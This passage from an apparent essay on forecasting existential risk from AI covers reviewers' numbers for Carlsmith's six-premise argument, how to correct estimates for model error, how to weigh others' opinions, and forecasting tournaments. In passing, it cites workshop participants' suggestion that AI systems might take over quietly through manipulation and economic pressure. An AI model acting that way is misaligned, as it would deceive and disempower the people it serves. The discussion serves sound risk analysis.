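Twelve other people, including philosophers and AI risk researchers, reviewed Carlsmith's report using a similar survey, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Among them were Ben Garfinkel and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), whose answers are in their copies of the survey. Nine of the twelve gave a single number for every premise. For these nine, the table compares the product of those numbers with the overall probability each reviewer stated.

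| Reviewer | Six premises, in order (%) | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77, 90, 75, 90, 95, 98 | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65, 90, 75, 90, 80, 95 | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75, 65, 65, 80, 50, 90 | 11.4% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65, 50, 70, 63, 64, 98 | 9.0% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55, 80, 50, 40, 50, 80 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous | 90, 50, 80, 10, 90, 70 | 2.3% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25, 80, 40, 65, 20, 50 | 0.52% | 0.5% |
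| Garfinkel | 30, 80, 15, 50, 30, 75 | 0.41% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75, 20, 0.1, 30, 0.5, 98 | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Of the other three reviewers, Soares merged several premises and stated an overall probability above 77%. David Wallace gave no number for the last premise. His numbers for the first five multiply to 1.7%, and he stated an overall probability of 2%. A second anonymous reviewer gave no number for alignment difficulty and only upper or lower limits for several other premises.

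Eight of the nine complete rows match closely, but this would be evidence of consistent judgement only if the reviewers had estimated the total separately. At least three calculated it from their other answers instead. Garfinkel gave his overall probability as "My answers imply a probability of .4%." Eli Lifland wrote out the multiplication. Aschenbrenner listed the three inputs he had changed from Carlsmith's and reported the result, about 1.3% with Carlsmith's timelines and 0.5% with his own. For these reviewers, the match shows only that they did the arithmetic correctly.

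Garfinkel later said that he had been a little surprised by how small his total was, and would have predicted "closer to a couple percent". That is about five times the product, even though his row matches almost perfectly. If he changed only his answer on alignment difficulty, he would have to raise it from 15% to 74% to reach 2%. He thought that the number of premises might have biased his answer downwards, even if the argument does need many steps. He had already said in his review that he found it hard to judge high-impact failures and disempowerment separately, and would rather estimate disempowerment directly.

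Although the arithmetic is exact, Lifland's 30% also understates his full estimate of the danger. He put the probability of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at about 35–40%, because some such catastrophes would not fit the six premises.

Aschenbrenner's total depends partly on Carlsmith's judgement. Aschenbrenner thought Carlsmith's 80% for incentives seemed right, and simply accepted his 40% for alignment difficulty and 65% for high-impact failures. He may also have adjusted twice for the possibility that disempowerment would not be catastrophic. He gave disempowerment 20% and said he was mostly counting catastrophic cases, but then gave only 50% to disempowerment being a catastrophe. If the 20% already excluded the milder cases, the last premise should have been close to 100%, and his total would have been about 1%.

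Daniel Kokotajlo's row is the exception. His premises multiply to 44%, but he stated 65%, and he explained that his real view was more pessimistic than the product partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. He gave 77% to timelines, so a total of 65% implies an 84% chance that the other five premises hold if APS systems become feasible. His separate answers for those five multiply to only 57%. To reach 65% without changing his timelines, he would need to average about 97% on the other five. The mismatch shows that he did more than multiply his answers, but it does not show that he reached 65% without deferring to others. Carlsmith's list of Kokotajlo's main points includes an "argument from minimal deference to pessimists".

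Across reviewers, 13 of the 15 possible pairs of premises are positively correlated, so people who thought one premise likely tended to think others likely too. Twelve reviewers are too few to prove much, and the pattern doesn't show that any of them failed to condition properly. The correlations may arise because a few general attitudes, such as confidence in institutions, influence many of the answers.

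A reviewer whose independent judgement of the total matched the product might still hold a different final belief, after allowing for other routes to catastrophe, mistakes in the argument or other people's opinions. The survey's question covered only scenarios in which all six premises are true, but the heading in Carlsmith's published table is "Overall ~p(doom by 2070)", which sounds much broader. This distinction is clearest for David Thorstad, whose total is about one in five million. That is the correct product of his six inputs, but to hold it as a final belief about AI catastrophe, he would have to be almost certain that neither the argument nor his inputs contained a serious mistake.

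## Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

An author can allow for mistakes in an argument by raising or lowering the estimate it produces, depending on what the mistakes might be.

### Uncertain inputs, wrong structure and missing causes

Engineers use models that combine the failure rates of equipment and human operators to estimate how often a nuclear reactor's core would suffer damage. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in these models. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into a model, such as a pump's failure rate. Model uncertainty is doubt about how the model represents events, and completeness uncertainty is doubt about what it leaves out. An earlier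 NRC notice gives as examples of omissions phenomena that nobody has recognised and factors that analysts know about but have no agreed method for including.

Ruth's argument could fail in all of these ways. She may be unsure whether the probability of 0.5 she gave the third premise should be 0.3 or 0.7. Events may not follow her three steps. She also knows that her argument leaves out the possibility that a small group uses obedient AI to seize power.

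Carlsmith's argument has similar problems. Martin, Chrisman and Englander built a computer version of it, which they describe in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, and participants in a workshop on their model questioned its structure. They said AI systems might take over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, without first causing a trillion dollars of damage. Some developers might also have aligned systems by the time others release misaligned ones, so anyone judging the later premises has to consider cases with and without that protection. The participants also pointed out that rapid technological or social change, which the model leaves out, could end in catastrophe without any system seeking power.

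Adding a route to catastrophe that the model left out can only raise the total. If Ruth's premises have a 20% chance of all being true, and there is a 5% chance of catastrophe by another route when they aren't, her total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24%. Errors in the model's inputs or structure can make the estimate too high or too low.

### Replacing single numbers with distributions

Analysts often handle uncertain inputs by replacing each number with a distribution, which is a range of possible values weighted by how likely each one is. A computer draws one value for every premise, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. The result is a spread of products, which analysts can summarise in several ways.

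Suppose an argument has two premises, and Ruth thinks a thorough investigation of each would leave her either 10% or 70% confident in it, with equal chances. Her average for each premise is 40%, and multiplying the averages gives 16%. If she draws the two values independently, the four equally likely products are 1%, 7%, 7% and 49%. Their mean is still 16%, but their median is 7%.

Martin and colleagues found the same pattern in Carlsmith's argument. They started with his six inputs and gradually widened the distribution around each one. The median product fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean fell only very slightly. The mean would have stayed level if they had fixed the mean of each input instead of its median.

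The reason is a standard identity for two uncertain quantities x and y:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y).

E stands for the mean, and the covariance, cov(x, y), measures how much x and y tend to be high or low together. When the inputs are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean of the product is the product of the means, no matter how wide the distributions are.

The answer changes when inputs rise and fall together. Suppose Ruth's two premises depend on the same unknown fact, so that both values are 10% or both are 70%. The product is then either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%. Her original 16% was too low because it left out the premises' common cause, as did the naive product in the example about governments. Nuclear analysts call a version of this problem the state-of-knowledge correlation, and Drouin and colleagues devote an appendix to it. Martin and colleagues treated Carlsmith's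 inputs as independent, though they thought the inputs probably weren't.

They also fitted distributions to the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers. The result gave a 50% chance that an expert would put the total below 1%, and a 10% chance that an expert would put it above 15%. However, the simulation drew each input separately, so one simulated expert could combine Kokotajlo's timelines with Thorstad's view of alignment, though no reviewer held both. Among the nine reviewers who gave a single number for every premise, the median product was 3.5%.

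### Bates's 1.6%

Alex Bates drew a much stronger conclusion from this kind of simulation in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about a chain of steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that artificial general intelligence is invented. Multiplying their average answers gave 18.7%, and their direct estimates of the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI averaged 23.2%.

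Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each using a randomly chosen respondent's answer for every step. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The simple average was around 15%, but Bates's headline estimate was the geometric mean, 1.6%. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, and a few tiny numbers can pull it far down. In Ruth's example with four products, the geometric mean is 7%.

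Bates defended this choice by arguing that "means are misleading" when people multiply very uncertain probabilities. In one of the essay's examples, a clothes shop learns that the average person has slightly fewer than two legs and orders lopsided trousers. Another example comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of other civilisations when there should apparently be many. If God tossed a coin and created ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails, the mean would be five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none.

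Both illustrations are correct, but neither is about the probability of a single event. Suppose that one of Bates's simulations gives the true risk and nobody knows which. In 1,000 such situations, there would be about 150 catastrophes. Someone who used the geometric mean would expect only 16, and would offer odds of about 60 to 1 against something that happens about one time in seven. The simple average is the right summary of uncertainty for someone deciding what credence to have.

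Martin and colleagues call the apparent fall in risk "only an illusion" and explain why the Fermi paradox is different. The question there is how likely it is that there are no other civilisations, which depends on how much of the distribution lies at the low end. Greater uncertainty can make an empty galaxy much more likely even if the expected number of civilisations stays the same. In the AI case, each simulation already gives a probability of catastrophe, so the overall probability is the mean of those probabilities.

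The effect reverses if the author lists the steps to safety instead of the steps to disaster. Suppose humanity survives only if two conditions hold, each with a probability of either 10% or 70%. The median chance of survival is 7% and the mean is 16%. Anyone who preferred the median would then conclude that uncertainty raises the chance of catastrophe from 84% to 93%.

Calling each simulation a possible world is also a problem, because a simulation mixes several people's opinions. A low product does not show that the world itself could be safe in that way. Bates acknowledged relying on the survey to represent reality and warned that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the inputs are correlated. How to combine different people's estimates is a separate question, but parameter uncertainty alone does not reduce 15% to 1.6%.

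The spread is still useful for deciding what to investigate. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), from the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares two ways to win $100. One is a fair coin toss. The other is an investment that pays if a business goes public, and the investor, who knows little about the business, puts the chance at 50%. Both bets have an expected value of $50, but research could greatly change the estimate for the business and would not change the estimate for the coin.

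Bates argued that if the risk might turn out to be either very low or very high, it is worth spending money to find out which, because a policy designed for the average risk might suit neither case. Governments might give up much of the economic benefit of AI to avoid disaster if the risk is high, but could treat AI more like a natural pandemic if it is low.

Some philosophers would object to using a mean at all. *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a post on the EA Forum, describes their view with an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. There is no obvious basis for any exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste, so these philosophers would allow a range such as 10% to 80%. Unlike a distribution, a range has no weights and therefore no mean. Someone with a range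 of 10% to 70% for each of Ruth's two premises could report a product between 1% and 49%, but would need some other rule to choose a single number.

### The formula for an unsound argument

Distributions over the inputs do not allow for a bad structure or a missing cause, because the model multiplies probabilities for the same premises in every draw. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) provides a simple way to include those doubts. The paper is about scientific reports on disasters such as asteroid impacts and accidents at particle accelerators.

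Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Since the argument is either sound or unsound, P(X) is P(X and A) plus P(X and not A). Applying the chain rule to both terms gives

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

P(X|A) is the model's output. P(A) is the probability the author gives to the argument being sound, and P(X|not A), the fallback, is the probability they would give to catastrophe if they learned that the argument was unsound. For an estimate like Carlsmith's, a sound argument has to be logically valid, use concepts that fit the real situation, start from reasonable inputs, and include every important route to catastrophe.

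| Model output | Trust | Fallback | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 10% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 70% | 1% | 3.8% |
| 77% | 70% | 10% | 57% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 1% | 11 in a million |

In the first row, the corrected probability is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.065. It is a weighted average of the output and the fallback, so it lies between them. The less the author trusts the argument, the closer the corrected probability is to the fallback, which can be higher or lower than the output. If the output and the fallback are both 5%, the result is also 5%, however little the author trusts the argument.

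Ruth can use the formula to check her move from 20% to 30%. If she trusts her argument 60%, her fallback must be 45%, because 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.3. That is a high figure, and a critic can ask her to defend it. Her argument left out the chance that a small group seizes power, which would justify part of the increase, but adding that route at 5% raised her estimate only to 24%.

The formula assumes that the author has not already allowed for the same doubts, as Carlsmith partly did when he chose his inputs.

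Ord and colleagues suggest estimating how far to trust an argument by considering separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it adequately, and whether the calculations are correct. In an argument about AI, the theory might include the claim that capable systems tend to seek power, and the model would be the list of premises. Someone who is 90% confident in the theory, 80% confident in the model if the theory is adequate, and 99% confident in the calculations should be about 71% confident in the whole argument.

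Serious errors occur even in careful work. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, and it reached 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Ord and colleagues also cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a lower limit on the rate of serious error, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

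If the chance of a flaw is only one in a thousand, the correction barely changes an estimate of 5% or 10%. But an argument about unprecedented technology deserves much less trust than a typical scientific calculation, so the correction can matter even for estimates of that size. Nobody has a record of similar AI arguments to calculate the right level of trust from, so the 70% in the table is only an illustration.

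A second argument can help, because if two arguments each have a 30% chance of being unsound and their errors are independent, the chance that both are unsound is only 9%. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, for using this approach. Its first argument was that any black holes the collider produced would quickly decay. The second was that stable ones would be unable to shed their electric charge, and the third was that astronomical evidence ruled out dangerous ones even if both earlier arguments failed. Arguments about AI usually share assumptions, as Martin and colleagues point out, so several of them provide less protection than the same number of independent arguments would.

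### When the output is tiny

The formula matters most for very small outputs. In the last row of the table, the argument contributes about one in a million to the total and the fallback contributes ten in a million, so more than 90% of the corrected probability comes from the one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is unsound.

*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a LessWrong post, makes the same point about very high probabilities. In its example, an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. A reader with no other information should be much less confident than that, because the model is far more likely to be flawed than a one-in-a-billion upset is to occur.

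In a talk at Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a number means little when the chance of a mistake in the estimate is so much greater. Ord and colleagues had already calculated how safe the collider would have to be if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought that anyone who relied on so low a figure should give an argument for it.

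Thorstad's 0.00002% raises the same difficulty. With 99.9% trust in his argument and a 1% fallback, the estimate rises to about 0.001%, roughly 50 times higher. To keep the total below one in a million with that fallback, he would have to trust his argument at least 99.992%. If he instead allowed a 10% chance that the argument or its inputs were seriously wrong, the fallback would have to be below about 1 in 120,000 to meet the same limit.

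The best defence of his number is that the fallback should be that low. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (December 2025), Thorstad argues that strong claims about the distant future deserve tiny probabilities unless someone provides good evidence for them. The post is mainly about longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a moral priority, and does not defend the 0.00002% itself, but the same reasoning applies to it. There are countless detailed stories about the future, most of them incompatible with one another, so most must have very low probabilities. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and it would be absurd to raise it to 1% out of modesty about one's reasoning.

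Thorstad also doubts a specific step in the case for AI catastrophe. That case usually relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek power because it is useful for so many goals. *What power seeking theorems do not show* separates the claim that power would help many agents achieve their goals from the claim that they are likely to pursue it. Evidence for the first claim does not by itself establish the danger. If the second claim does not follow from the first, the main argument for giving AI catastrophe more than a tiny probability is much weaker.

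This defence shows that a low fallback can be reasonable, but probably not that it should be as low as 1 in 120,000. Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied under the post that the carol scenario is nowhere near as credible as the claims it was meant to parody. Carlsmith's six premises also describe a fairly specific sequence of events, whereas the fallback has to include every other way AI could cause an existential catastrophe. There is much less reason to assign a tiny default probability to such a broad category than to one detailed story. Doubts about instrumental convergence also don't apply to catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse obedient systems.

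### Where the fallback comes from

Someone who learns that their main argument is unsound needs another way to estimate the risk. One option is the outside view in its original sense, also called reference class forecasting, which relies on similar past cases. According to the EA Forum, the idea goes back to a 1993 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo. The method works well when many past cases closely match the one in question, but there is no set of past encounters with highly capable AI to draw on.

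Martin and colleagues considered five classes that people have proposed for AI catastrophe. One is the arrival of a new species. Humans displaced other animals, largely through greater intelligence, which suggests a high risk. Three others are arguments for existential risks, long-range predictions in general, and predictions that a technology would transform society. All three have a poor record, which suggests caution about the AI argument. The fifth is the set of centuries that could be the most important in history. If every century starts with an equal chance, it seems unlikely to be this one, but the writer Holden Karnofsky has argued that the present period is unusual anyway, because economic growth cannot continue at its current rate for more than a few thousand years.

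Even a poor record needs careful interpretation. People often warn that something terrible will happen unless others act, and then others act. Counting those warnings as failed predictions makes the people who gave them look less reliable than they were. But treating a warning as a forecast is the opposite mistake, because it overlooks how hard people may work to prevent the disaster. Predictions of human extinction are also less informative than predictions of smaller disasters, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one, so the record would consist entirely of failures whatever the risk had been.

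Users of the model by Martin and colleagues choose how to weight Carlsmith's argument against these comparisons. If the argument yields 5% and the outside estimate is 1%, a simple weighted average is 4% when the argument gets three times the weight, and 3% when the weights are equal. Participants in the workshop on the model favoured equal weights.

This resembles the formula from *Probing the Improbable*, but the fallback in that formula is the rate at which predictions with unsound arguments come true, while the outside estimate also includes predictions with sound ones. If a tenth of past predictions of a certain type came true, the rate among those with unsound arguments was probably lower. That rate is even harder to find than the overall one.

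When no reference class fits, people often choose a probability that seems to express enough uncertainty. Ben Garfinkel, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, wrote in a post on the EA Forum that a credence of around 10% can be a reasonable first reaction to many possible threats to human survival. He observed that the risks that worry the existential risk community most tend to be the hardest to analyse. Someone who starts at 10% and later learns the truth has a 90% chance of finding that there was no danger. A 10% fallback for AI may therefore reflect how little anyone knows, and further research would be more likely to lower it than to raise it.

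In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere questions the argument itself, objecting to long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts. Many early arguments about dangerous AI concerned systems quite unlike those that deep learning later produced, and it is unclear which of their conclusions still apply. Sempere offers the argument for a land value tax as a comparison. In theory such a tax distorts nobody's decisions, since the amount of land is fixed, but in practice officials have to value the land separately from everything built on it, and the conclusion may fail at that point.

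Sempere also suspects that the available arguments are a biased sample. People who find the case for AI catastrophe convincing may spend years improving it, while those who find it silly usually work on something else. A reader may therefore be unable to rebut the case even if a good rebuttal exists. Like the problem with vague concepts, this is a reason to trust the argument less, but it does not determine which estimate to fall back on.

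Sempere proposes taking a model's probability, asking whether its concepts are robust enough to support the reasoning, and estimating the risk if they aren't. This decomposition has almost the same form as the formula. Sempere criticises estimates of 80% or more, but Sempere's own estimate for "doom", about 10%, is still twice Carlsmith's original product. General distrust of an argument does not have to lead to a very low estimate, and Sempere thought unknown factors should pull very high estimates towards 50%.

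Many people would describe all of these adjustments as "taking the outside view". Kokotajlo objects that this gives weak methods a reputation that only reference class forecasting has earned. He has heard people use the phrase for extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a bias, deferring to a crowd and doubting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. By his standards, the comparison between AI and a new species is just an analogy, because the cases are few and do not match closely.

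Kokotajlo is especially wary of correcting for bias by intuition. A person might notice that their friends are unusually worried about AI and halve their estimate, without evidence of how large the bias is or any thought about biases in the other direction. He accepts that every method on his list is sometimes appropriate, but objects to calling them all "the outside view". One reviewer of his post replied that remembering to take the outside view, broadly defined, had often improved their own predictions. That may be true, but a reader can judge an adjustment only if its author says which method produced it.

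## Allowing for what other people believe

Ruth lowered her estimate from 30% to 10% because people she respects give much smaller figures. None of them had shown her a new argument or found a mistake in hers. Whether she was right to lower it depends on how much evidence an unexplained opinion provides, and on how much weight each person's opinion deserves.

### Why an opinion counts as evidence

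A person's opinion is evidence about a question if they would probably have held a different one had the answer been different. Gregory Lewis gives an example in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. Someone who thinks the bins go out on Thursday leaves for work on Tuesday and sees that all the neighbours have put theirs out. The neighbours have offered no arguments, but a whole street is unlikely to have the wrong day, so the person should doubt their own memory.

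Lewis defends a much stronger claim, that a person's own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally reliable person. In his main argument, Adam and Beatrice are looking at a tree. They are epistemic peers, meaning that they are equally likely to judge the question correctly. After they tell each other everything they have noticed, Adam is 80% confident that the tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% confident. An outsider who hears only the two numbers has no reason to favour either person and should choose 60%. Adam has no reason to favour himself either, so he should also choose 60%. If he moves back towards 80% because the shape of the leaves still looks convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since they are why he said 80%.

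Averaging helps more as the number of people grows. If their errors are independent and about equally large, the typical error of the average is the typical individual error divided by the square root of the number of people, so averaging 100 guesses cuts the typical error to a tenth. When the others know more, a person should move most or all of the way to their view. Lewis compares an expert to an atomic clock and a layperson to a sundial, which adds no information once someone has read the clock.

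People often refuse to defer to experts they consider biased. Lewis would ask them, "How are you better?" An amateur who accuses economists of ideological bias may have the same bias and know less economics. According to a review in The Philosopher, Nathan Ballantyne similarly argues that people may habitually see bias in others because they are biased toward overlooking their own.

One objection is that modesty is self-defeating. By Lewis's own account, most philosophers who study disagreement reject views like his, so a modest person should defer to them and stop being modest. He replies that many of them may be defending a person's right to stand firm, without claiming that doing so is more accurate. He also exempts modesty from its own rule, which he admits is inelegant. The objection makes it awkward to insist on strong modesty, but it does not show that Adam would be more accurate at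 80% than at 60%.

Other philosophers think that doubting one's own way of reasoning is incoherent, because forming the doubt relies on that reasoning. Daoust, in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, accepts modesty in at least some social settings, such as juries, where people with limited abilities have to work together. *Modest epistemology*, an MIT dissertation, makes a stronger case for modesty, arguing that disagreement with a peer matters only because it can be rational to be unsure what it is rational to think.

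Deference also has a practical problem. If everybody deferred, nobody would produce the independent judgements that make deference worthwhile. One reader of Lewis's essay simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow in turn, with each person combining their own observation with the average so far. Individuals were most accurate when they gave the crowd about 78% of the weight, though the exact figure depends on the simulation's assumptions. When they gave it more, the group learned so slowly that individual guesses became less accurate too. Lewis's solution is for people to keep developing and defending their own views while acting on the combined one.

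Choosing the right experts is hard. Lewis mentions astronomers who once thought space travel was infeasible. They knew how much acceleration it would take, but their training didn't equip them to judge whether anyone could build a rocket to provide it. Judging the danger from AI also takes expertise from more than one profession. A machine learning researcher may know a lot about training AI systems but very little about how governments would respond to a trillion-dollar accident. Lewis suggests that people could decide for themselves which considerations matter and defer to others on how much each one matters. Ruth could do this by keeping her three premises and asking a different group about each.

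### Two ways to average

Suppose Ruth's impression is 30%, another person's is 3%, and she wants to give them equal weight. The simple average is 16.5%.

She could instead average the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Odds of 3 to 7 are 0.429, and odds of 3 to 97 are 0.031. Their geometric mean is

√(0.429 × 0.031) = 0.115,

which is a probability of 0.115 / 1.115, or about 10%. This is the figure Ruth settled on, so her final belief is what she would get from giving equal weight to her own 30% and a typical opinion of 3%.

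The simple average is right if one of the two figures is correct and Ruth cannot tell which, for the same reason it was right for Bates's simulations. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both people have read the same evidence and each has overstated or understated its strength by some factor. On the log-odds scale, the difference between 0.1% and 1% is about as large as the difference between 1% and 9%, because both are roughly tenfold changes in the odds.

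Each rule has a weakness. The simple average barely depends on how low a low estimate is. Averaging 30% with 1% gives 15.5%, and averaging it with one in a million gives 15%. Averaging log-odds is so sensitive to low estimates that a single person who says 0% makes the result 0%, whatever everyone else thinks.

The two ways of averaging also respond differently to new evidence. If Ruth and the other person both see evidence that doubles the odds of catastrophe, averaging their log-odds gives about 19% whether they average before or after updating on it. Simple averaging gives 28% if they average first and 26% if they average afterwards. But simple averaging is more consistent when people split the risk into separate causes. If Ruth divides her 30% into 20% for misaligned AI and 10% for misuse, and the other person divides their 3% into 2% and 1%, the simple averages of the parts still add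 up to 16.5%. The log-odds averages of the parts add up to 9.9%, slightly less than the 10.3% for the whole.

Neither rule can produce an answer outside the range of the original opinions, and sometimes the right answer is outside it. Lewis borrows an example from Hal Finney. Two people want to know whether two coins both landed heads, and each has seen a different coin. Both coins are heads, so both people say 50%. Each can then work out that the other saw heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have said 0%. Both should move to 100%, even though they agreed on 50%.

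The same thing can happen with weaker evidence. If two people start at 10% and each privately learns something different that doubles the odds, both will say 18%. Their combined evidence quadruples the odds, which would justify 31%. Lewis concedes that simple averaging does not quite work as a rule for peers, but expects a better rule to give roughly the same results. This may be true for AI risk, because most of the arguments are public and people disagree mainly about how strong they are.

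### Why the weights are hard to choose

In Lewis's example, Adam and Beatrice could settle who is the better judge by checking thousands of trees. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, so people have to look at other signs of good judgement, such as how long someone has studied the subject or how their earlier predictions turned out.

Ben Garfinkel examined Eliezer Yudkowsky's predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had by then begun to say publicly that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. He has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else, and many people gave his opinion extra weight. Garfinkel argued that it deserved no more weight than the opinion of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject at length.

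In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably by around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he imagined a few programmers achieving a breakthrough with very little computing power, but progress since then has depended on huge amounts of it.

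Garfinkel himself called these examples cherry-picked. In a comment under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he later admitted he had not done much to weigh them against Yudkowsky's experience and early insights. One critic replied that working on new questions leads to a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have often just avoided making large claims. The critic thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky deserved more of it than almost anyone.

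Garfinkel answered that an innovative thinker need not be well calibrated, meaning that events they call 90% likely may not happen 90% of the time. Someone can be the first to notice a danger because they are too easily convinced. This seems right for anyone who needs a probability. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to read his arguments, but it gives little support for adopting his estimate.

Sempere's worry about a biased sample of arguments also applies to the opinions of groups, since the average view among specialists partly reflects who chose to specialize. Superforecasters could err in the opposite direction. They earned their reputation on short-run questions, often about politics and economics, where expecting little change is usually right, and that habit could mislead them about a technology with no precedent.

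In both groups, some people also influence one another. Garfinkel worried about "deference cascades", in which newcomers adopt a prominent person's view and others then defer to the newcomers. The square-root rule fails in such cases. If the errors of any two people in a group have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 opinions is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. The problem is worse if people do not say whether their figures include other people's opinions.

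Some people defer only partly to worried experts. In an online discussion of Sempere's doubts about AI risk, one participant put the risk this century at around 5%. They found the arguments of very worried experts fairly persuasive and started from a "middlingly high" probability, then lowered it because they thought those experts' social circle had probably distorted their views.

The same participant noticed that this gives worried people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a specialist believes the risk is 30% and knows that readers will divide the odds by three, which would leave them at 12.5%. To leave them at 30%, the specialist would have to say 56%. Readers who suspect this will apply a larger discount, which penalises honest specialists. Another participant saw no sign that people were exaggerating for this reason, but thought that many people say 5% when they mean only that they cannot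 rule the danger out. This participant asked why such people had chosen 1 in 20 when 1 in 1,000 would express the same thing.

### The Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to bring the two groups together was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, the 169 participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. One question was how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median was 2.13% and the AI experts' was 12%. For human extinction from AI by 2100, the medians were 0.38% and 3%.

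The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts. For questions about dates after 2030, they instead rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would say. In both groups, those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Among the experts in the top fifth, who numbered only five, the median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3%. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community and have often discussed forecasts together, so their success may be weak evidence of good judgement about AI.

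The two groups still disagreed widely at the end, partly because they had different expectations about when powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, compared with their earlier 0.225% for extinction from AI without that condition. The experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%, which took it from about nine times the superforecasters' figure to six times. With the deadline extended to 2200, the figures were 3% and 7%, so the experts' estimate was little more than twice as high. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon after AGI a disaster would happen.

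The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's short-run questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. However, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that participants underestimated progress in AI, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in forecasts of the following period. AI experts underestimated progress, but superforecasters and the general public underestimated it more.

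These results are a reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress, but they give less reason to doubt them about the danger, since a person can be wrong about when powerful AI will arrive and still be right that people will control it. The survey answers suggest that if the superforecasters had been certain of AGI by 2070, their estimate of extinction by 2100 would have risen to about 1%, which is still below what the experts said without that assumption.

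### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller and more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptical about AI risk, and nine of those were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community recommended the other eleven, who were domain experts concerned about AI risk. The organisers deliberately chose groups that disagreed strongly, so the gap between them does not show how far apart superforecasters and experts usually are.

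Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds. The two groups could summarise each other's positions well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

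The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045. The sceptics' starting point was that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group's was that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

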